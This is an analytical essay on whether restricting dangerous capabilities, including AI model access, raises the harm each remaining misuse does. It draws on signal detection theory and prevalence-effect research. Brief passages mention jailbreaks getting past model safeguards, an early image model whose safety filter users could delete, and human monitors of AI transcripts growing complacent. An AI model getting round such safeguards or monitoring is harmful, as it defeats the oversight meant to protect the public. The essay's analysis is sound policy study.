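# Does restricting a capability raise the harm each remaining misuse can do?

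## What is the claim, and why does it matter for AI?

Restricting a capability means making a harmful ability harder to obtain or use. Governments have long restricted enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and AI companies now restrict some of their models, mostly because of what those models can do in hacking and biology. The usual argument for restriction is that if fewer people can do a dangerous thing, fewer will do it, and less harm will follow.

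The scarcity argument is an objection to the last step. The argument is that when a restriction makes some kind of misuse rarer, people stop checking for it, and institutions stop training and paying for defences against it. An attacker who still gets past the restriction would therefore succeed more often, or do more damage before anyone reacts.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Harm per misuse is the average damage from one attempted misuse, or the chance that the attempt succeeds times the damage if it does. Failed attempts count, so a scam email that everybody deletes lowers the average. Total harm is the number of attempts times the harm per misuse.

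The argument has a modest version, that restriction raises the harm per misuse, and a strong version, that it raises total harm. Suppose a restriction cuts scam attempts from 1,000 a year to 200, while the average loss per attempt doubles from $10 to $20. The modest version is true in this case, but the strong version is false because total losses fall from $10,000 to $4,000. So an experiment showing that people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare supports the modest version but doesn't settle whether the strong one is true.

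Average harm per misuse can also rise without any loss of vigilance. If a restriction stops clumsy attackers but not skilled ones, the average goes up even though no remaining attack does more harm than before. In crime statistics or incident reports, this selection effect would look much the same as the loss of vigilance that the scarcity argument describes.

Versions of the argument appear in fields that rarely cite one another. In economics, Quercioli and Smith argued in *Counterfeit $$$* that law enforcement against counterfeiters can lead people to check the notes they receive less carefully. In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) described in *Hacking The Human* a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining malicious emails as automated filters remove more of them. In AI policy, Sayash Kapoor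 and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restriction relies on a single chokepoint, and that its failure will do more damage if society has not also invested in resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it.

The two mechanisms differ somewhat. The email version concerns the attention a person gives a message in a few seconds, while Kapoor and Narayanan are worried about budgets and institutions, which change over years. "Vigilance" covers both, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

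An early version of the claim about AI came in response to OpenAI's 2019 decision not to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear of spam and fake news. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, objected to the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that Stalin's doctored photographs worked because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter them, but it did little damage because everyone knew about it. Zhang limited the argument to what the essay calls deceptive technologies. For destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, Zhang thought heavy restriction was the only protection, since knowing about a bomb does not shield anyone from it. The third link in the chain, from lower vigilance to greater harm, therefore holds only where vigilance provided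 some protection to begin with.

### Misses, false alarms and the cashier's problem

Much of the evidence on vigilance comes from psychology, which has its own terms for mistakes. A cashier checking banknotes is a convenient example, partly because two central banks have tested how well cashiers spot counterfeits. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) reports tests from 2014 and 2015 in which 261 Dutch and German cashiers were each given 200 euro notes and asked to pick out the fakes. Each set included 20 counterfeits taken from circulation.

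The cashiers caught 88% of the fakes. The other 12% were misses, which are threats that a person takes for something harmless. The cashiers also raised false alarms, rejecting 4.8% of the genuine notes, or about nine in each set. The 250 ordinary consumers did worse, catching 79% of the fakes and rejecting 8.3% of the genuine notes.

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are fake or malicious. It was 10% in the test but is far lower in ordinary life. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) reports that about one US dollar note in 10,000 is counterfeit. Retailers take in around 120 notes a day, according to a figure cited by van der Horst and colleagues, so at the American rate a shop would see one fake roughly every twelve weeks. A shopper who receives one or two notes a day would wait fourteen years or more. The 88% comes from people whose only task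 was to find fakes, in a pile that held far more of them than usual, so it probably overstates how well people do at a busy till.

The number of fakes a cashier misses depends on the cashier's sensitivity and decision threshold, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* why researchers need to measure both. If we place every note on a scale by how suspicious it looks, genuine notes cluster towards the low end and fakes towards the high end, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two clusters. When it is zero, the clusters coincide and the cashier is guessing. The decision threshold is the point on the scale above which the cashier rejects a note.

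If both clusters follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is a fake that the cashier catches, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The cashiers' averages give 1.18 − (−1.66), or about 2.8, and the consumers' give about 2.2. These are rough figures, since they treat each group as if it were one typical person.

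A cashier who starts missing more fakes may have become worse at telling the notes apart (lower sensitivity) or only more reluctant to reject one (a higher threshold). The miss rate alone cannot distinguish the two, because misses rise in both cases. False alarms, however, rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the threshold rises. With cleaner notes in the set, cashiers in the banknote test caught nearly one more fake out of 20, but their false alarms also rose and their sensitivity did not improve, so they had only become more willing to reject notes.

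At work, a cashier's threshold might drift the other way. With a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and 120 notes a day, the cashier would turn away about six honest payments every day to catch one fake every few months. Suppose the cashier finds this intolerable and accepts only one false alarm per 1,000 genuine notes. With the same d′ of 2.8, the formula gives a hit rate of about 40%. More than half the fakes would get through, even though the cashier could still tell fakes from genuine notes as well as before.

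### How developers and governments restrict AI, and who has to stay alert

The most basic restriction on an AI model is to keep its weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and tamper with it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in which users could switch off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. A company that keeps the weights private lets customers send requests to a model on its own servers, and its security staff have to guard the weights against theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, recommends limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority.

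A developer can also give the most dangerous abilities only to users it has checked, as frontier developers now commonly do. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026), and organisations have to apply for it. OpenAI did something similar in May with a limited preview of a cybersecurity model (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). This kind of restriction requires the developer to judge applicants well. Many of those it admits are professional defenders, who look for holes in a system before an attacker finds them, so the restriction at least aims to leave some defenders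 better equipped.

For everyone else, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, programs that score a prompt or an answer for danger and block it if the score is too high. Like the cashier, a classifier has a decision threshold and makes both kinds of mistake. It can block a harmless request. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat. It can also miss a harmful one, as in a successful jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. If the help was with a scam, the next person in a position to notice is the victim, who sees only an email and doesn't know that a filter failed.

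Monitoring differs from the other measures because it is itself a form of vigilance. Shah and colleagues describe automated classifiers, checks on a model's internal activity, and manual audits of its output. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention so that the company can monitor for safety. Since the developer is the one watching, the scarcity argument could apply inside the company as well as outside it. An auditor who has read a thousand harmless transcripts is in much the same position as the cashier.

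Governments add legal limits. In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips going to China. In June 2026 it went further and intervened in the release of particular models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to this as a long-term arrangement. Such limits require officials to know what a model can do and to notice when someone evades the rules.

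Victims, professional defenders, developers and governments do not all see the same base rate of misuse. A developer can record the requests its model refuses, so a company with good logs might see as many attempted misuses after a restriction as before it, or more. Someone who receives a phishing email sees only what got past every earlier barrier. Professional defenders are somewhere in between, depending on how much developers tell them, and a government may know only what companies report. Rarity could therefore make the public less vigilant without making developers less vigilant, so the second link in the chain needs separate evidence for each group.

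Supporters of restriction also dispute the direction of the effect. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, in which someone acquires and uses the capability, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Capability restrictions act on the first stage, while most vigilance belongs to the later two. If the scarcity argument is right, success at the first stage weakens the later ones. Anderljung and Hazell expect that restriction can strengthen them, for instance when a provider that controls access to its model can trace a harmful text back to the user who requested it. Their main worry is instead that restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. Shah and colleagues also list "societal readiness" alongside access limits. Their example is using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker who obtains a dangerous capability can do less with it.

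## When does more harm per misuse outweigh fewer misuses?

In the scam example above, a restriction cut attempts by 80% and the average loss per attempt doubled, yet total losses still fell. To work out how far the average would have to rise to cancel the benefit, we can write total harm as

H = N × p × d,

where N is the number of attempted misuses in a year, p is the share that succeed and d is the average damage per success. Harm per misuse is p × d. Risk analysts use much the same formula. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The first two multiplied together are N.

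A restriction raises total harm only if the average harm per attempt (p × d) grows by a larger factor than the number of attempts (N) shrinks. Cutting attempts by 80% divides N by five, so the average harm per attempt would have to more than quintuple. In the scam example, the average loss per attempt would have to rise from $10 to more than $50.

The same test can take the form of an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. If ε is the elasticity of harm per misuse with respect to N, then for small changes

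% change in H = (1 + ε) × % change in N.

Total harm therefore rises as attempts fall only if ε is below −1. In the scam example, ε is about −0.43. Even at a constant −0.5, cutting attempts by 90% would roughly triple the harm per misuse but reduce total harm by 68%. But the elasticity need not stay constant. People might barely react when a threat becomes half as common, but stop checking altogether when it nearly disappears.

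For the test to work, N has to count only the attempts that get past the restriction, such as the phishing emails that a filter lets through. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead count an attempt whenever a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, whether or not an AI model's safeguards get in the way. They hold the number of attempts fixed, and safeguards lower p by making each attempt take longer. Both methods give the same total harm, but harm per misuse can rise under one and fall under the other, which is one reason to judge a restriction by the total.

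A forecast that lowers N but leaves p and d unchanged would also assume that the scarcity argument is false. The US Department of Homeland Security had used a similar formula for terrorism, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that this was inadequate because the three factors usually depend on one another, and choices that affect one feed back into the others. Multiplying N, p and d works for calculating harm after the event, but it is hard to predict what p and d will be once N has changed.

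Economists have studied this kind of feedback in infectious disease. Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, reviewed research on how strongly demand for protection responds to a disease's prevalence. As a disease becomes rare, fewer people get vaccinated, so early success makes eradication progressively harder. Of roughly forty vaccines then on the market, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target. Philipson and Posner (1996), in *The Economic Epidemiology of Crime*, applied the idea to crime and argued that victims' precautions, which rise and fall with the crime rate, can offset public spending on crime control.

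Lower vigilance can offset the benefit of a restriction, but it cannot by itself push total harm above its original level if people adjust their precautions to that total. If harm did rise above that level, people would be at least as careful as before. Fewer attempts against people at least as careful would then do less total harm, which is a contradiction. Under the scarcity argument, a restriction therefore backfires only if people respond to something other than total harm, such as how often they see an attempt, or respond too slowly.

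### The ceiling on lost vigilance

The chance of success, p, cannot exceed 1, so it can grow at most by a factor of 1/p. If 20% of attempts succeed now, the success rate can at most quintuple. If d is unchanged, a restriction that removes 90% of attempts would then at least halve total harm, even if every remaining attempt succeeded. More generally, lost vigilance alone cannot make a restriction increase total harm if the share of attempts that remain is smaller than the share that used to succeed.

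| Attempts removed | Harm per misuse must grow by more than | Lost vigilance alone could do this only if p was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50% |
| 80% | 5 times | 20% |
| 90% | 10 times | 10% |
| 99% | 100 times | 1% |

The ceiling is tighter for attacks that already succeed more often. If one scam email in 1,000 works, p could in principle grow a thousandfold, so the ceiling rules out very little.

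But most scam emails fail for reasons unrelated to vigilance. The recipient may never open the message, or may have no account at the bank it imitates. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps and multiply the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before. Vigilance affects only some of those steps. Suppose recipients recognise 80% of scams, and only one in 200 of the scams they miss leads to a loss. The overall success rate is then 0.2 × 0.005, or one in 1,000. If recipients recognised no scams, the rate would rise only fivefold, to one in 200.

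The tighter limit is therefore one divided by the miss rate. The cashiers in the banknote test missed 12% of the fakes, so complete inattention could multiply the number of fakes they accept by about eight. The cashier who tolerated only one false alarm per 1,000 genuine notes would miss about 60%, or five times as many as in the test. If a drop in counterfeiting caused that whole change, counterfeiting would have to fall by more than 80% to leave shops with fewer fakes. Experiments are needed to measure how far people's thresholds move when threats become rarer.

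When an attack has to get past several checks, the effects of lapses multiply. Two successive checks that each miss 20% of attacks let through 4%, so if both lapsed completely, successes could rise 25-fold. An institution that neglects all its checks at once can therefore lose much more protection than it would if one employee were inattentive.

The damage from a successful attack can keep growing as long as there is more to lose, while the probability of success can't exceed 1. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of ransomware attack, the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. The researchers suggest that this could simply be because probability has that limit.

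The National Research Council committee noted that better flood protection encourages people to build on floodplains, which increases the damage when a flood does get through. A levee can thus reduce the number of floods while making each one more expensive. Similarly, a company that stopped testing its backups because ransomware had become rare might lose months of work in an attack that would once have destroyed only a day's work, even if the attacker's chance of getting in was the same.

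The strong version therefore has to rest on rising damage per success, or on attacks that rarely succeed now mainly because somebody notices them.

### Selection and the harm that remains

Lost vigilance mostly raises p, and neglected resilience mostly raises d. The two overlap because an attack that nobody notices can also do damage for longer. The selection effect doesn't require either change.

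Suppose 90 novices each do 1 unit of harm and 10 experts each do 20, for a total of 290 and an average of 2.9 each. If a restriction stops all the novices and none of the experts, the average rises nearly sevenfold to 20, even though no individual misuse has become worse, and the total falls to 200. This selection effect alone cannot make a restriction increase total harm, because removing attackers only subtracts their harm from the total.

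It does make it easier for the other two causes to raise total harm. The restriction in this example removed 90% of the attempts but only 31% of the harm. If lost vigilance or neglected resilience then raised the experts' average from 20 to more than 29, total harm would exceed the original 290. That is a rise of 45%, whereas the simple test seemed to require a tenfold rise. The rise needed depends on how much of the harm came from the attackers whom the restriction stops. If the experts had been succeeding half the time, a complete loss of vigilance would double their harm to 400. The ceiling does not prevent this, because the novices' failures may have kept the average success rate low, and because experts may do more damage when they succeed.

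In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers AI systems that could coach people through making a virus and planning an attack with it. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, such systems would increase the number of people able to engineer a virus 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but would increase the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newly capable people would have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti thinks they would be much less likely to attempt an attack than people with one (at most 0.06 per million a year, against 0.3 per million).

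Now imagine a restriction that prevented all of this. It would leave 91% fewer capable people and an 86% lower yearly risk, but the risk per capable person would be more than 50% higher, without anybody having lowered their guard. For the restriction to backfire, the average epidemic would have to become more than seven times as deadly because society had neglected its defences. Righetti assumes 2.5 million deaths in both scenarios, so the figure would have to exceed 17.5 million. These are one researcher's judgements, and the range for the baseline risk alone runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. But I find a sevenfold rise hard to

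 explain by neglect alone, since a natural pandemic would still give governments reason to keep vaccines and hospitals ready.

A survey of experts implies a lower threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Given those estimates, the restrictions would increase expected deaths from such epidemics if they made the average one a little more than three times as deadly.

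The share of harm that comes from novices depends partly on how hard the attack is. *Who Should We Fear More* mathematically models a biological attack as a series of steps the attacker must complete. In this model, when there are many steps, the likely perpetrator is a highly capable actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Stopping novices would therefore remove little of the risk from a long, difficult attack, but much more of it once technology had reduced the number of steps.

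### When one success is enough

Adding up the year's damage makes sense for scams, where no single case matters much. With an engineered pandemic, people may care mainly about whether it happens at all. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When N attempts each have a chance p and N × p is far below 1, the total chance is almost equal to N × p, so the backfire test hardly changes. If p is one in 100,000, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 10 lowers the total chance from about 0.1% to about 0.01%, unless p rises.

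Restriction achieves less when successes are likely. If each of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Removing 90% of the attempts cuts the expected number of successes from ten to one, but leaves a 63% chance of at least one. Removing 90% of the remaining attempts lowers that chance to just under 10%.

The ceiling on lost vigilance also gives less protection when a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. If a restriction removes nine of them and the last is then certain to succeed, the expected number of successes falls from two to one, but the chance of a catastrophe rises from 89% to 100%.

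*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people could end it, and counted about 180,000 authors with at least five publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to engineered plagues. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people it would be 251 years, but if one of them had a 15% annual chance, it would fall to 4.2 years. These probabilities are assumptions, but if they held, one determined actor could undo nearly all the benefit of excluding 177,000 others.

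Rare, very large events can also dominate the average damage. Righetti found that most estimates of the average death toll from an epidemic lay between 1 million and 4.5 million, but fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million after excluding epidemics that killed more than 100 million people. Incident counts can therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 ordinary misuses a year do 1 unit of harm each, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does a million units. Expected harm is 2,000 units a year, half of it from the disaster. Now suppose a restriction removes 90% of the ordinary misuses, but people neglect resilience, which doubles the damage a disaster would do. Expected harm rises to 2,100 units, even though the incident count is 90% lower in almost every year.

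### Attackers who switch to other means

Some attackers whom a restriction stops will try something else. Righetti mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that failed several times to make biological weapons such as anthrax and then turned to sarin, a nerve gas. An estimate of total harm therefore has to include the number of attempts the restriction diverts to other methods, multiplied by their chance of success and the average damage when they succeed.

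In the scam example, the restriction removed 800 attempts and saved $6,000. If 400 of those attempts became telephone scams with an average loss of $15, they would add $6,000 in losses and cancel the benefit. Email users' lower vigilance would account for only $2,000 of the remaining losses, since the 200 remaining email attempts would have cost $2,000 anyway at the old average of $10. Researchers who counted only email scams would miss the $6,000 in telephone losses, and those who counted all scams might wrongly attribute that $6,000 to lower vigilance.

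## Why do people miss rare threats?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which participants report whether a target is among the items on a screen. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known experiment in 2005. Its participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). At those rates, a participant who saw 1,000 displays would miss 35 of the 500 common targets but only 3 of the 10 rare ones, so the number of misses falls even though the miss rate more than quadruples.

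Later experiments found the same effect with simulated baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. Training doesn't seem to remove it, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible. The size of the effect depends on the task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the searches contain one.

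Many real threats are much rarer than the targets in these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game that provides some evidence about very low base rates. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These figures don't show whether players miss an item more often in total when it becomes rarer, because 1% and 0.15% are only the limits of the two groups. If an item's frequency fell from 1% to 0.15% and its miss rate rose from 8% to 73%, players would miss it about 11 times in 10,000 bags instead of 8, which would support the strong version of the scarcity argument. If its frequency fell to 0.075% with the same rise in miss rate, they would miss it only five or six times. The groups also contained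 different items, and the rare ones may have been harder to recognise.

### Lower sensitivity or a higher threshold?

As with the cashier, the extra misses could occur because people become worse at telling targets from non-targets, perhaps because long stretches without a target bore them. People could also miss more targets because they require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which is sensible when most alarms would be false.

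A 2010 paper by Wolfe and Van Wert, whose abstract Schneier on Security quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, tested these explanations. In a simulated baggage search where 98% of bags contained a target, participants raised more false alarms, so their thresholds had moved in the opposite direction from when targets are rare. In a second experiment, they made the frequency of targets rise and fall in a wave over 1,000 trials. Participants' decision thresholds followed the frequency, but their sensitivity did not change.

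People also answered "absent" sooner when targets were rarer. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people require about each item and how long they search before giving up. For moving displays, however, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect to how much evidence people require.

A recent review supports the threshold explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of about 50%. Thresholds were higher when targets were rare, by about 1.8 times the typical spread between participants, while sensitivity did not reliably differ. The shift in thresholds did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because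 smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies that find little or no effect go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues were also able to analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Inattention may still play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Someone who answers "absent" without really looking will miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms, so a lapse in attention can resemble a higher threshold for answering "present".

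But frequent lapses should also lower measured sensitivity (d′). Suppose a person normally catches 90% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but answers "absent" automatically in 30% of cases. The hit rate falls to 63% and the false-alarm rate to 3.5%, which reduces d′ from 2.9 to 2.1. Since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in sensitivity, lapses probably don't explain most of the effect across studies.

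### How much should a sensible person relax?

An ideal observer is an imaginary person who knows the base rate and makes the best possible use of the evidence. If they consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad, they should minimize errors by calling a case a threat whenever it is more likely to be one than not.

We can place cases on the scale of suspiciousness from the cashier example, with harmless cases centred on 0, threats centred on d′, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A case at point x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to occur among threats as among harmless cases. If b is the base rate, multiplying this by b/(1 − b) gives the odds that the case is a threat. The odds are even at the threshold

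t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − b)/b] / d′.

The error rates are then

miss rate = Φ(t − d′) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z.

With d′ = 2 and a base rate of 20%, the threshold is 1 + (ln 4)/2, or about 1.69, and the observer misses 38% of threats. At a base rate of 1%, the threshold rises to 1 + (ln 99)/2, or about 3.30. This is well above the centre of the threat cluster, so the observer no longer flags even a typical threat and misses 90% of them.

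| d′ | Base rate | Miss rate | Missed threats per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | All errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 76 | 36 | 112 |
| 2 | 1% | 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 201 | 201 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 93% | 278 | 18 | 296 |

When threats become rare, an observer with a d′ of 2 (a measure of how well they distinguish threats from non-threats) misses a much larger share of them, but the number missed falls from 76 to 9 per 1,000 cases. An observer with good judgement can therefore miss 90% of threats even when harm has fallen substantially.

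By this standard, the participants in the 2005 experiment lowered their vigilance too little. If their false-alarm rate at a base rate of 50% matched their 7% miss rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.95. At a base rate of 1%, an ideal observer with that sensitivity would have missed 53% of targets, but the participants missed 30%.

When sensitivity is poor, the number of missed threats can rise even as threats become rarer. If the base rate falls from 50% to 30%, an observer with a d′ of 0.5 starts to pass almost everything, because such weak evidence seldom outweighs the knowledge that most cases are harmless. This adds 77 misses per 1,000 cases but avoids more than 180 false alarms, which is reasonable if the two errors are equally bad, though the victims of the missed threats might consider a miss worse.

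That comparison keeps the total at 1,000 cases by replacing the removed threats with harmless cases, but a restriction removes threats without adding harmless cases. If we start with 500 threats and 500 harmless cases and remove threats until they make up 30% of what is left, 214 threats remain and the observer misses 198 of them, slightly fewer than the original 201. If a smaller cut leaves 300 threats, the observer misses 234, more than with no restriction.

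So a weak restriction can increase the number of missed threats even when a stronger one would not. For an observer with a d′ of 2, this happens only when threats make up more than about three-quarters of all cases. Threats make up a much smaller share of banknotes and emails.

The result also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the observer accepts k times as many false alarms for each extra threat caught, and the formula becomes

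t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − b)/(kb)] / d′.

When threats become rarer, a very cautious person benefits mainly from having fewer false alarms, and only a little from missing fewer threats. With d′ = 2 and k = 25, the miss rate rises from about 3% at a base rate of 20% to 38% at a base rate of 1%. Although there are 95% fewer threats, missed threats fall only from 5.5 to 3.8 per 1,000 cases, while false alarms fall from 373 to 45.

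If the observer is even more cautious, a fall in the base rate can increase missed threats even when it is already low. When k is 1,000, a fall from 5% to 1% roughly doubles them, from 0.07 to 0.16 per 1,000 cases. But this observer would treat 84% of harmless cases as threats at a base rate of 5%, and 56% at 1%. Few shops or offices could work like that, although a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous material might accept many more false alarms than a cashier would.

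### How people learn that threats are rare

Unlike an ideal observer, real people have to learn the base rate. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) describes an experiment by Lau and Huang (2010) that separated experience from instructions. Lau and Huang told participants that targets would appear either 50% or 10% of the time, whatever the true rate was. Participants' error rates followed the true rate rather than the stated one, but they may not have believed the instructions. In a different study, doctors who expected more abnormal chest X-rays searched the same images differently, and van der Horst and colleagues found that people detected more counterfeit notes when told to expect more.

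Seeing a target often may make it easier to recognise, and it may also teach people when to expect one. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these two effects in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*. Their 16 participants looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. Displays with a 95% chance of containing a T alternated with displays that had a 5% chance, so participants could learn which kind was coming.

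In one condition, the T was always the same colour, so participants saw it often in the 95% displays and it stayed familiar. In the other, the rare T had its own colour, so participants hardly ever saw it. They missed more of the rare targets in both conditions, but the increase was about twice as large when the rare target was also unfamiliar. Expectation therefore affected how often participants missed the target even when it was familiar.

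Godwin and colleagues also tracked eye movements. Participants looked at rare targets about as quickly as common ones, but were less likely to report a rare target after looking at it. Similarly, a recipient might read every word of a scam email without recognising it as a scam.

If experience influences people more than instructions do, warning them that a threat still exists may have little effect when they never encounter it. This is part of the reasoning behind planting harmless fake threats in their work.

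### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Some experiments have found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from very threatening to not threatening at all, and asked whether each person was a threat. After the first 200 faces, the share from the threatening half of the range fell in steps from 50% to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. Those who saw fewer threatening faces began to call faces threatening that they had earlier called harmless, while the other students' judgments did not change.

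The same thing happened in simpler and more abstract tasks. As blue dots became rare, students started calling purple dots blue, even when Levari and colleagues warned them that blue dots would become less common, or offered money for consistent answers. In another study, 84 students acted as an ethics committee for research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

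If people respond to real threats in this way, restriction could make them more vigilant, at least towards ambiguous cases. A skilled attacker's email is likely to be ambiguous, because the attacker has worked to make it look genuine. But Levari and colleagues' tasks had no objectively right answers, unlike checking whether a banknote is counterfeit. A face counted as threatening because earlier raters had judged it so, and the students could not discover that they had been wrong.

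Which of the two effects occurs depends largely on whether people find out if their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports both effects in the same people. The researchers analysed the answers of 51 participants, who judged coloured dots with and without feedback after every answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Participants became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

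Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how often they say "yes". When they say it less, they may suspect they are being too strict and relax their definition. People with feedback can see that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less often.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar difference in visual search between people who received feedback and people who did not. When targets appeared in 20% of displays instead of 80%, the 106 participants who received feedback missed a larger share of them. The 98 who received none did not reliably miss more, but they made more false alarms. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger rise in the threshold.

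The evidence that people widen their concepts is less extensive than the evidence for the prevalence effect. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a researcher reported reproducing Levari and colleagues' first result from the original data, but said a student's attempt to repeat the experiment online had failed. Lyu and colleagues did find the widening online. In their second experiment, which used shapes, however, people who had first done the task with feedback kept the strict thresholds they had learned and did not widen their concepts.

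Outside the laboratory, people usually get feedback on some mistakes but not others. A cashier who rejects a genuine note hears about it at once from the customer, but may never learn which note was fake. With email, people may discover they fell for a scam when their money disappears, but may never learn that they deleted a genuine message. The kind of error people hear about seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which feedback that exaggerated misses made participants too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual effect.

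Threats that stay hidden for a long time, such as a stolen password that the thief has not yet used, are particularly likely to make people complacent. Until the damage appears, someone who missed the threat has the same experience as someone who correctly judged that there was none.

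## What happened when counterfeit money became rarer?

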